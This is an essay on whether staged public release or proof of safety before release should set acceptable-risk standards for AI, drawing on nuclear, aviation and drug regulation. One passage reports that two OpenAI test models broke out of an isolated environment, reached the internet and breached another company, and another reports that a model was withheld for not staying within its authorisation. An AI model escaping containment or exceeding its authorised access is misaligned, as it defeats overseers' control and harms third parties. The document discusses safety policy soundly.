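# How staged public release of new technologies informs acceptable safety standards

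## What acceptable risk and staged release mean

A safety standard is a stated requirement, in law or in a developer's own rules, that a product must meet before anyone sells or uses it. American manufacturers sold cars for more than half a century before the federal government set any safety standards for them, and those standards drew on what had already happened on the roads. With a new medicine, the public must wait while the company tests it on volunteers and patients and submits the results to a regulator. The company may sell the medicine only if the regulator agrees.

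In nuclear power, driverless cars and artificial intelligence (AI), some developers and scholars want to release a new system in stages and use experience to decide how safe it has to be. Others want proof of safety before a system reaches the public. Some of the disagreement seems to come from the two sides meaning different things by "risk" and "safety".

### Risk and safety

A hazard is anything that could do harm, while risk also takes into account how likely that harm is. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, illustrate the difference with hurricanes. One area gets a severe hurricane once in 200 years, and a similar area gets an equally severe one every 20. Both areas face the same hazard, but the first faces a tenth of the risk. Engineers commonly express risk as the probability of harm times its severity, and Habli (2025) gives this as the technical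 sense of the word in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*.

Multiplying probability by damage loses information, though. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one person and a one-in-a-million chance of killing a thousand people both come to 0.001 expected deaths, but few people would treat them alike. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) instead defined risk as a set of triplets, R = {⟨s, p, x⟩}, with one triplet for each scenario, where s is something that could go wrong, p is its probability and x is the damage it would do. Because any such list may have gaps, they also extended the definition to allow for missing scenarios. Much of the case for early release rests on those gaps, because ordinary users do things with a product that nobody thought to put on the list.

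The probabilities can also be unreliable. Mitcham reports in the encyclopedia entry *Risk and Safety* that formal risk assessments are usually wrong by a factor of between 10,000 and a million, and that most underestimate the risk. That figure, which comes from a 1991 book, looks high as a general rule, but a far smaller error would be enough to make an intolerable product look tolerable.

The usual definition of safety comes from William Lowrance's *Of acceptable risk* (1976), written under the auspices of the US National Academy of Sciences: "A thing is safe if its risks are judged to be acceptable." Habli similarly defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Lowrance covered measuring risk and judging safety in separate chapters. In *Public safety*, an editorial about the book in the American Institute of Physics' magazine, Harold Davis wrote that scientists and engineers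 can estimate a risk, but the public or its representatives must decide whether to put up with it. Acceptable risk is therefore a level of risk that those entitled to decide judge worth bearing for the benefit, a value judgement that can't be made from measurement alone. Habli doubts that even estimating risk is as free of judgement as this suggests, since the people who do it have to make choices about uncertainties they cannot quantify, such as how users will actually behave.

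Lowrance's definition has drawn objections. In a 1983 engineering ethics textbook, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger added that whoever judges the risks needs adequate knowledge of them. Without that condition, a dangerous product would count as safe if the public accepted it in ignorance. The political theorist Langdon Winner thought it was a mistake to frame safety as a question of acceptable risk. He argued in 1986 that people who set out to remove a workplace danger have a clear goal, but lose sight of it once they start weighing acceptability, which requires comparisons and judgments on which nobody agrees. The definition also fits some extreme cases poorly. No surgeon would call a desperate operation safe, even though it may be well worth the risk to a dying patient.

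Winner's complaint is a fair description of a lot of safety regulation, but it gives regulators no other standard to aim at, because zero risk cannot be the standard. Healy (1978) observed in *What is hazardous?* that nothing is absolutely safe. A regulator who demanded absolute safety would have to ban every car and every medicine, and patients would go on dying of diseases that the medicines treat. As Kaplan and Garrick put it, people cannot avoid risk and can only choose between risks. Nor could any manufacturer show that it had met the demand, because even a million harmless uses would not rule out a small chance of harm on the next one. The standard therefore has to allow some risk, and how much depends on what people get in return. Fischhoff (1994) argued in *Acceptable Risk* that even a tiny risk should be weighed against the benefits of the technology that brings it, rather than ignored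 because it is small.

Even standards that look purely technical contain this value judgement. ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares this with UL 4600, a standard written for driverless vehicles. Under UL 4600, the developer produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer also defines "safe" in that document. ISO 26262 covers injury to people, while UL 4600 adds damage to property, animals and the environment, so the same driving could meet one definition of safety and fail the other.

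### Acceptance and acceptability

Suppose a family lives beside a chemical works for thirty years and never complains. The family accepts the risk in the sense that they put up with it, but whether the risk is acceptable depends on the moral question of whether they should have to. Perhaps nobody told them what the works emits, or perhaps they could not afford to move. People can also reject an acceptable risk, as when they refuse a vaccine whose risk is tiny beside that of the disease.

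Kasperson (1983), in *Acceptability of human risk*, doubted that people do much accepting of technological risks, because others mostly impose those risks on them. Taebi (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, argues that policymakers nevertheless tend to look at acceptance. If they look only at that, they can miss ethical problems, especially when a risk crosses borders or falls on later generations, who cannot protest before they are born. Taebi wants policymakers to examine both social acceptance and ethical acceptability.

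*Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* (Tang, Wei and Ren, 2026) draws a finer distinction. It reserves "acceptance" for the judgement that an exposure is justified enough to live with or support, and uses "tolerance" when people endure a risk without endorsing it. Acceptance in the plain sense covers both, so it doesn't necessarily imply endorsement. The paper also sorts risks by who controls them: the people who run the risk themselves, an employer or company, or a public authority that imposes or justifies the risk on everyone's behalf. The same physical danger can be tolerable in one of these settings and outrageous in another, because trust matters more when somebody else is in control, and fairness matters more when the decision is collective. The paper is a short review that proposes this framework without testing it, but the sorting is useful for AI. Someone who asks a chatbot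 about a rash has more or less chosen the risk, while someone whose voice a fraudster imitates with the same company's software has not.

Habli asks to whom a risk is acceptable "and given what else", and wants the people affected, or representatives they trust such as regulators, to take a real part in answering. Fischhoff likewise wants the views of everyone who may be exposed. But in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the proceedings of a workshop, Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society argues that power can determine how much risk is acceptable and who carries it. A company that releases a product in stages, and decides by itself when to move to the next stage, is deciding for everyone how much risk is acceptable.

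### Kinds of release and of development

Staged release means releasing a technology to successively larger groups, or in successively stronger versions, with a review between stages. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) describes the interval as time to watch for malicious use and study possible harms, and notes that substantial research of this kind takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A company that widens access on fixed dates, regardless of what it finds, defeats the purpose of releasing in stages.

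OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses the term "iterative deployment" for its policy of releasing each generation of AI models and learning from its use before releasing the next. This amounts to staged release in which each stage is a new model, which the company may well give to everyone on the first day. Full public release refers to the release of a single system to anyone who wants it, without a smaller group trying it first.

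Developers also choose how people can access the system. Solaiman arranges the options on a scale of six levels: fully closed, staged access, use on the developer's own servers, access for other people's programs, downloadable, and fully open. As long as the model runs on the developer's machines, the developer can watch for misuse, limit what users do and cut them off. The developer loses that control by publishing the model's weights, which are its numerical parameters. Anyone with enough computing power can then run or alter the model, and nobody can recall it. Solaiman adds that downloading makes it easier for users to weaken or disable safety controls such as content filters.

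Closed development means building and testing a technology without public access until its developers or a regulator judge it safe. It need not be secret or exclude inspectors and hired testers. Centralised development means concentrating the work in one project or a few, usually under a government or an international body. Either can exist without the other, though people often confuse them. Drug development is closed but not centralised, because rival companies each develop their own drugs without public access. A single international laboratory could let the public use everything it made. An objection to centralising the work may therefore not apply to ten competing firms that each withhold their models from the public until testing is done.

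### What people can learn from a release

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) calls a technology experimental when people have only limited experience operating it, and so cannot straightforwardly judge its risks and benefits from that experience. Introducing such a technology is an experiment on society, whether or not anyone calls it one. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* names two obligations that follow from treating it as an experiment: monitoring it closely, without which nobody learns anything, and being able to stop it.

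An experiment of this kind might yield three distinct kinds of knowledge: how large the risk is, what risk people will accept, and what prevention costs. For example, if people use a hypothetical product for 100 million hours in a year and it injures 100 of them, the injury rate is one person per million hours. The hours are the exposure, meaning the amount of use over which harm is counted. This rate is a decent estimate of the size of the risk if injured people report their injuries and next year's users resemble this year's, but it doesn't establish whether one injury per million hours is too many.

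If customers know the injury figure and keep buying, their purchases are some evidence that they accept the risk. Economists call this revealed preference, which means inferring what people value from what they do rather than what they say. But if 40 of the 100 people injured were passers-by, the sales figures would provide no evidence of what those 40 would have agreed to.

Suppose the engineers then find that a guard costing $5 million a year would prevent half the injuries, at $100,000 per injury prevented. Release made it possible to calculate that figure, which would have been a guess before anyone had built the guard and counted the injuries. Somebody still has to decide whether $100,000 is too much to pay to spare a stranger an injury. If the guard were very cheap, the manufacturer would look bad for not fitting it, even if the risk were small and every customer were content.

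The three also interfere with each other. A release is supposed to reveal people's attitudes, but it can also change them. Tang and colleagues note that people may tolerate a fairly high level of exposure once it is familiar and routine. Acceptance can therefore grow from stage to stage while the risk stays the same, and fewer complaints may reflect habit. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a study of biofuels, takes a more hopeful view of this sort of change. It counts "moral learning" among the benefits of an experimental introduction, meaning that people find out how their values work in practice and may change how they balance them.

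### Where the two positions part

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, formulated the dilemma that underlies this dispute and that van de Poel takes as his starting point. Early on, people can still change a technology but do not know how it will affect society. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that it is hard to change.

Advocates of staged release argue that nobody can say in advance how safe a new technology must be, and that developers should work out the standard by releasing the technology in steps and correcting what goes wrong. Others advocate proof before release, meaning that developers should show a technology is safe before they expose the public to it, if necessary by working in a closed or centralised project.

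They disagree on some factual questions: how much harm testers can find before release, how much use it takes to find the rest, and whether anyone can repair the damage once it appears. The last question may matter most, because learning from an error requires that someone is still able to learn afterward. Van de Poel traces the gradual approach partly to the philosopher Karl Popper, who had in mind experiments in a limited part of society, and a product that reaches every country in a week does not obviously fit that description. Even if they agreed on the facts, they would still disagree about whether continuing to use a thing amounts to consent, who may decide on behalf of people who never used it, and how to weigh the harm of releasing too early against the harm of withholding something useful.

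The comparison with consent in medicine gives only limited support to advocates of prior proof. A volunteer in a drug trial usually bears the risk individually, and doctors can usually describe the possible effects beforehand. The risks of a new technology may be collective, like those of a reactor meltdown, and some may be unknown, so the information people need in order to consent does not exist yet. Van de Poel also points out that requiring consent from everyone affected would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to the rest.

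## The case for letting staged release set the standard

In 2019 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI opposed any plan to turn AI into a product. He feared what commercial incentives would do to the company. He also thought researchers should make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe before anyone used it for almost anything. OpenAI describes AGI as AI that is generally smarter than humans. Until it was safe, Achiam wanted pure scientific research. In 2020, in front of colleagues, he told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that releasing something was a terrible idea.

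By November 2023 Achiam had changed his mind, and he explained why in a series of posts defending Altman, whom OpenAI's board had fired a week earlier. He disclosed that he worked for the company and had a financial interest in it. He now thought it hard to overstate how much OpenAI had learned about safety by letting other companies build on its models and by releasing ChatGPT. He had also come to define safety as "a negotiation between stakeholders about acceptable risk." He wrote that everyone the technology affects is a stakeholder, but that they can take part only if they know there is something to negotiate.

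This dealt with a problem that had bothered him in 2019. He had wanted the public to have a large say in how AI was used, but only a few people understood how it worked, and he couldn't see how everyone else could contribute. After ChatGPT, millions of people had at least some experience to argue from.

### The argument in premises

Achiam was writing short posts, so he left some steps out. Put together with OpenAI's own statements, the argument goes roughly like this:

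1. No single level of safety exists above which a technology is safe and below which it is not.
2. How much risk is acceptable depends on the people it affects.
3. Those people can judge only a technology they have met.
4. Staged release lets them meet it while mistakes are still small.
5. The safety standard should therefore come from staged release.

The first premise holds partly because risk comes in degrees and partly because safety is defined as acceptable risk. Few people on either side would deny it. But some levels of risk can still be unacceptable even if the premise is true. For example, although nobody can name the one correct error rate for a chatbot that gives medical advice, some rates are so high that no informed patient would agree to them.

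The second premise is moral, so someone who thought acceptable risk was whatever produced the most total benefit could reject it without making a factual mistake. Much of the view's appeal also comes from this premise, because it takes the decision away from a small group of experts.

The third is a factual claim about people, and I think only a weak version of it is true. People form sensible opinions about surgery without having had any. A public demonstration, a trial with a few thousand volunteers or a good newspaper report might tell them enough to judge a new technology. Achiam asked only that stakeholders be "aware and engaged", which doesn't require them to be customers.

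The fourth premise is also factual, and most of the argument depends on it. Suppose a fault harms one user in a thousand. A company that starts with a thousand users should expect to hurt about one person before it looks at the results, while one that starts with 100 million should expect to hurt 100,000. Staging clearly helps in this case, but it helps much less if a single user can do enormous damage, because a small first stage may include that user. It also helps less if the harm takes years to appear, or if the next version fails in a way that the current one doesn't.

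The conclusion is about what developers should do, so the argument needs another moral premise, that developers may expose people to a risk to find out whether they accept it. The first stage is also a problem, because nobody has used the product yet. Someone, usually the developer, has to decide that this stage is safe enough before users can show whether they accept the risk.

Achiam added that the broader public seemed to have roughly agreed that OpenAI's products were safe enough for everyday tasks in many domains. He offered no survey to support this, and people disagree about whether using a product shows that someone accepts its risks.

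### How OpenAI has stated the policy

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for iterative deployment, which meant releasing less powerful systems first so that nobody would have only "one shot to get it right" with a very powerful one. It said a gradual transition would give people time to try the systems, governments time to regulate them, and society time to work out what it wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI also argued that planning in a vacuum was very difficult because most expert predictions had been wrong so far.

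These are mostly factual claims about how people learn, and OpenAI didn't treat them as permanently true. It wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, and that it would then significantly change its plans. Those harms included empowering malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and accelerating an unsafe race. OpenAI gave no test for recognising such a shift, but it did call for independent audits before new releases, and for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, declare a model safe to release or withdraw it. Someone would have to write those standards before the release they applied to, so even in 2023 OpenAI wasn't proposing to rely on release alone to set the standard.

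Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) contrasted two views of progress. In the first, progress is discontinuous, and AI jumps from solving toy problems to changing the world. Developers can only practise for that jump, which means treating weak systems with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI said this was why it initially held back GPT-2, a text-writing model from 2019. In the second, progress is continuous, and AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Developers can learn how to make the next system safe by watching people use the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

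The case for release now depends on a forecast that progress will be smooth, because otherwise lessons from one model may not carry over to the next. OpenAI hedged on this, writing that insights from earlier models and training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also accepted that a future model's risks might be unacceptable even given its benefits. In that case, it might test the model in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release things the AI had developed but not the AI itself. The last option is a form of closed development, in which a company could sell a medicine its AI had designed without letting any outsider use the AI.

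In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) described an expanded version of the policy, which he called resilience. He argued that society needs to encounter, understand and adapt to each level of AI capability in turn, and that no laboratory can do this alone. For example, a very capable model might make it easier to create a new pathogen, so society would need defences that work against any pathogen, whichever company's model was involved. Altman still called iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI had figured out, but wrote that it was not meant to be the company's only safety strategy. He expected periods when AI developers and governments would have to solve serious problems together before going further.

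He also promised to be cautious when uncertain and to relax constraints as evidence came in. A developer can also learn from experience by releasing first and tightening constraints after an accident, but his approach requires the developer to find evidence before loosening anything.

OpenAI moved further in this direction later in 2026. It withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation, according to a statement from the company's head of safety systems reported in CBS News's *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Then, on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). They also wanted developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards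 before passing each successive capability threshold, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). For the strongest systems, this is close to what advocates of prior proof have asked for. Iterative deployment presumably remains the policy below the thresholds.

### Wildavsky on trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) made the general case in *Trial Without Error*, a letter about nuclear power to the magazine *American Scientist*. Writing days after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, he attacked the idea that nobody should try a technology without a guarantee against mistakes. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

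He argued that people learn by making errors and correcting them, as scientists do when they reject a theory and voters do when they remove a government. In his view, people fix the faults of early models as they gain experience, so allowing fewer trials leaves more faults in place. He also argued that proving no harm will occur is extremely expensive, because there is always another hypothetical harm to rule out, and that doing nothing isn't safe either.

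Wildavsky called the two strategies anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, and resilience, which means being able to overcome difficulties after they occur. In the letter he wanted a balance between them, with society guarding in advance against only the most likely or most dangerous harms and dealing with the others as they came up.

Wildavsky took a stronger line in *Searching for Safety* (1988), where he argued that resilience is usually better, though he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a fairly critical review essay by Short (1990), Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people could predict the danger well and knew what to do about it. A town that floods every spring and knows how to build a levee should build one. If either condition fails, Wildavsky thought, anticipation would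 probably waste resources and might do more harm than good. He also wanted policymakers to judge a technology by its net benefit rather than by a standard of "no harm".

He expected trial and error to make people safer overall because of a principle he called the rule of sacrifice, which holds that the stability of a whole system depends on letting its parts take risks and sometimes fail. If a hundred towns try different flood defences and three of them fail, their residents suffer, but the other ninety-seven towns learn what not to build. If a national authority makes every town use the same design, nobody discovers its flaws until it fails everywhere.

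The obvious objection is that three towns flooded. Short objected that Wildavsky looked at total benefits and harms and gave little attention to who benefits and who is harmed. Vague future benefits are unlikely to reassure people whose lives may be damaged by someone else's errors. Short also doubted that companies' short-term interests fit the kind of trial and error that improves safety, and he noted that governments have concealed information too. He thought some of the credit Wildavsky gave to experience belonged to scientists and public health monitoring, which had discovered many of the hazards that society then learned to control.

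Katzman (1988), in a review of *Searching for Safety*, was much more sympathetic but had doubts about one of its main supports, the claim that richer societies are safer. If that is true, delaying a profitable technology indirectly causes deaths. Katzman accepted the claim as a broad historical fact but questioned whether small increases in wealth still improve safety in a country that is already rich. Utah, for example, was relatively poor but had a much higher life expectancy than wealthier Nevada. He also wrote that the least acceptable technologies are those that benefit many people and concentrate the harm on a few victims, and he counted spreading the financial loss as a form of resilience. I take this to mean that developers who want the public to tolerate errors in the early stages ought to be ready to pay for them.

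Wildavsky's theory supports AI companies less than it first appears to. He had in mind decentralised trials, in which many people try different things and one failure doesn't cause the others. In the 1979 letter, he wrote that he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the energy industry, because a society that relies on one source cannot respond well when that source fails. When a laboratory releases one model to hundreds of millions of people, it is running one very large trial. Several competing laboratories would be closer to what he wanted, if their models didn't all share the same faults.

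### Safety through slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) have less confidence in laboratories. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its large effects to take decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them. Adoption is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

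Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs turned out to be whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent accuracy in testing came from diagnoses that doctors had already made. This is good evidence that real use can expose faults that testing misses. It is also a reason for hospitals to adopt such tools slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to, partly because regulators will require it.

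They also place the main defences outside the model. If someone asks a chatbot to write a persuasive email, the email could be marketing or bait to steal a company's passwords, and the model can't tell which. Training the model to refuse would block honest users and barely slow a determined attacker. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work whoever wrote the email. Drawing on Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, they argue that methods applied before any harm occurs, such as formal risk analysis and precaution, suit AI poorly because its risks are hard to identify before deployment. They want policymakers to focus on resilience, which for them includes preparing in advance to limit damage.

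This resembles OpenAI's position, but the two differ on who controls the stages. Under iterative deployment, the laboratory controls them. Narayanan and Kapoor want control at the lowest level possible, with the businesses and people who use AI. For them, the important decision is whether a hospital or bank should trust a system with something that matters, and they expect the system to succeed at less important work first. On this view, a company could release a model to everybody on one day and there would still be stages, because nobody would let it prescribe drugs immediately.

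In one respect they are closer than OpenAI to the advocates of prior proof. They approve of aviation regulators holding AI to existing safety standards, and they say governments can and must regulate new high-consequence uses as these arise. So they want early access to the general technology, but evidence of safety before anyone relies on a dangerous application of it.

Their own counterexample is social media. Researchers still disagree about which social problems recommendation algorithms cause, whereas people can usually work out whether a car was at fault in a crash. Regulators have been slow to act, and competition has pushed companies towards feeds that rely more on recommendations. Trial and error works only if somebody can recognise the error and trace it to its cause, which may be very hard for some uses of AI.

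Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment rather than development. But in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and breached another company, Hugging Face. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks doesn't protect against a model that causes harm before anyone has adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor do concede that some measures they favour, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they advise governments to pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

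### Mowshowitz's reply to OpenAI

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, responded to OpenAI's 2025 statement in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025). He agreed that releasing models was helpful on balance at the time, given proper precautions. But he thought OpenAI did it mainly for business reasons, and that the safety argument happened to support the same choice. The safety argument could later stop supporting release while the business reasons remained.

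His main objection was to the idea of a continuous world. He expected "phase changes" between models, where safety measures that used to work stop working or no longer match the threat. He didn't expect AI to go from useless to all-powerful overnight, and these changes can happen even when capability improves steadily. A burglar may get slightly better at picking locks every week, but a particular lock will hold until he is good enough to open it. The householder therefore learns very little from fifty failed attempts about whether the next one will succeed.

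Mowshowitz also argued that anyone who refuses to respond to exponential growth too early will respond too late. Suppose the harm from misuse doubles with each new model, and a company needs two releases to build a defence. If it waits until the harm becomes unacceptable, the harm will be four times as large by the time the defence is ready. A standard based on the damage observed so far will be out of date by the time anyone applies it.

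The fears about GPT-2 look silly now, but nobody knew that beforehand, and holding the model back let OpenAI test them while it could still turn the model off. When Sam Altman later called the worry "misplaced," I think he overlooked that a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out not to exist.

Mowshowitz thought ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a huge increase in AI spending and interest, and that it helped turn OpenAI into a product company. This is a problem for the fourth premise, because a release that speeds up the whole industry leaves less time to study each stage and may make the next step larger. In 2023, OpenAI had listed accelerating an unsafe race among the possible risks of deployment.

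Mowshowitz mostly did not dispute the moral premise, though he complained that OpenAI kept appealing to democratic decisions without explaining how they would work. He wanted developers to use iterative deployment partly to find out when to stop. He also thought they could reasonably be much more aggressive if they kept the model under their own control, because they would have better options if something went wrong.

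Staged release is still probably the best way to find out what the standard should be for some harms, namely those that are individually small, that users notice and report, and that the developer can stop by changing or withdrawing the model. No laboratory could have worked out in isolation how often people would put up with a chatbot refusing a harmless question. But when a harm would be enormous the first time it happened, the developer needs a stopping rule in place before it makes the release that would test the rule. OpenAI promised in 2023 to change course if the balance shifted, but it gave no such rule. The thresholds it proposed in November 2026 are an attempt at one. OpenAI suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. That is a measure of capability, so somebody would still have to decide how much risk the public should bear at each level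 of capability.

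## The case for proving safety before release

In 2023 Sam Altman told a conference of software developers that "gradual iterative deployment" was the best way to address the safety challenges of AI. Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, responded with a parody in *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, published in The Hill. He imagined a drug company that admits its drug has safety problems and proposes to address them by having people start taking it now. He wrote that nobody would take such a company seriously, because drug makers have to make their case before they may sell to the general public. Mizrahi wanted AI companies to do the same, and to first test their products on informed volunteers in a controlled setting.

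His argument is about the burden of proof, which determines whether a product can be sold while nobody knows if it is safe. If critics carry the burden, the product stays on sale until someone shows that it does harm, whereas a maker who carries it can't sell the product until they show that it is safe enough. The choice matters most for new products, because there is hardly any evidence either way.

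There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the maker. It chose to create the risk and collects the profit, while some of the people it might hurt will never have bought the product. It also has the system and the engineers, so it can find dangers far more easily than an outsider can. Mizrahi's own reason is consent, since patients volunteer for a drug trial but nobody asked the public whether it wanted to take part in a trial of chatbots.

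A strict safety standard imposed before release delays a company's product, but the same standard imposed a year after release may lose the company revenue and customers, and some of those customers will side with the company. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk is acceptable, and they think a limit fixed in advance may prevent this. If the standard is developed through the release itself, people will negotiate it when the company has the most to lose from a strict one.

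Mizrahi goes too far in calling gradual release "utterly empty as a safety measure", since a small first stage limits how many people a fault can reach. His comparison with drugs is also loose. A trial can test whether a drug treats one disease, but a chatbot has thousands of uses, so it is hard to say what a trial of its "efficacy" would measure. These objections don't shift the burden of proof, but they make it harder to say what evidence would meet it.

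### Numbers fixed in advance

Some industries answer that with a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a given harm may be. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two in a 1986 policy statement. For the average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from the other accidents that Americans generally face. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

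Under the first goal, a plant may add to its neighbours' yearly risk of death no more than 0.1% of their risk from other accidents. If other accidents kill 50 out of every 100,000 Americans in a year, the limit is one death per two million people. The 0.1% figure was a judgement. Many industry commenters thought 1% more appropriate, which would have allowed ten times the risk, but the NRC kept 0.1%.

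The rest of the calculation uses existing American death rates. Risk scholars call this bootstrapping, because it uses the risks that society already tolerates to decide how much risk a new technology may impose. Oddly, if the roads became deadlier, the limit on reactors would loosen, even though the reactors had not changed. So even a standard that a regulator sets before a plant opens rests on past experience, which by 1986 included nearly thirty years of running commercial reactors. Advocates of prior proof can accept this up to a point, because the death rates came from car crashes, falls and other dangers that people already faced, and collecting them did not require exposing a town to a new reactor.

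The two goals cover only deaths, so an accident that emptied a city for decades without killing anyone would breach neither. The statement was not a regulation, though it influenced how the NRC decides whether to require improvements at existing plants.

According to Koessler and colleagues, British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant, and as "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between these limits, the operator must usually keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The upper limit is fixed, but this rule leaves some room for learning below it. For example, if a safety device gets cheaper, an operator who could once refuse to buy it may have to buy it.

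Civil aviation uses a much smaller number. American guidance from 1988 is that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so manufacturers cannot use test flights to show that a new aircraft meets the target.

Engineers have to calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If a control system and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in ten billion. But if both depend on the same hydraulic pipe, a burst pipe disables both, so the pair is no more reliable than the pipe.

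"Proof" in these industries therefore usually means an estimate from a model of the machine, and such estimates can be badly wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, compared two Tennessee nuclear plants, Watts Bar and Sequoyah, which share a design and an owner. The original calculations made an accident about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar, but recalculation cut that to twice as likely. The group also wrote that a backup shutdown system in General Electric's reactors had proved much less reliable in service than the risk assessments claimed. The group is a critic of the industry and presumably picked striking cases. Still, if recalculation can change a plant's apparent risk more than sixfold, meeting a threshold on paper is weak evidence that the plant meets it in practice. The backup system's shortcomings also emerged only in operation, as advocates of staged release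 would have predicted.

### Thresholds for AI

AI developers and regulators have mostly avoided stating how much risk is too much. Instead, they use stand-ins that are easier to measure, such as computing power. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 calculations to train. Capability, meaning what the model can do, is a closer stand-in for risk. Under a capability threshold, a developer whose model can give useful instructions for making a biological weapon might have to add certain safeguards before going further.

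Koessler and colleagues argue that developers should derive such capability thresholds from risk thresholds. The developer decides how much risk is tolerable, models how a capability could lead to harm, and looks for the capability level at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is a one-in-10,000 chance per year that a model enables an attack that kills thousands of people. Suppose also that twenty groups a year want to carry out such an attack, and the model would give each a one-in-1,000 chance of success. The risk is then about 2% a year, or 200 times the limit. Safeguards that stop 99% of the attempts would reduce it to 0.02%, still double the limit, so the developer would have to improve them or restrict access.

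Every number in that example is invented, and a real developer's numbers might not be much more reliable. If there were five such groups instead of twenty, the same model with the same safeguards would pass. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates for AI are still highly unreliable, and that a fixed limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits. They also complain that companies tend to ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm is. This can make a threshold too strict, because something else may prevent the harm, such as attackers having no access to the model.

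Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Four more joined later. Twelve companies had published safety policies by the time METR, a research group that tests AI models, published its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes such a policy. A model with "High" capability in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A "Critical" model could open up new routes, and needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the full document, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A risk threshold needs a probability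 as well as a severity, but OpenAI instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company decides what is sufficient.

European rules go further in requiring developers to commit themselves beforehand. Companies can show they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Developers who follow it must write down how they will judge whether a systemic risk is acceptable, and proceed with a model only if its risks meet those criteria. They must also define measurable tiers of risk, mainly in terms of capabilities, but they largely decide where to set those tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the European rules and a similar Californian law, applies to models the company has deployed externally and only in some cases to those it uses internally.

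A company that sets its own limits also has to worry about rivals with looser ones, which was part of OpenAI's argument for shared capability thresholds in November 2026. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at some competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. But the proposal doesn't settle how anyone would enforce the thresholds or what role governments would have, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The figures OpenAI published for its suggested measure, perplexity, come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Nobody could hold a competitor to such a threshold until outsiders could verify the figures.

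### Safety cases

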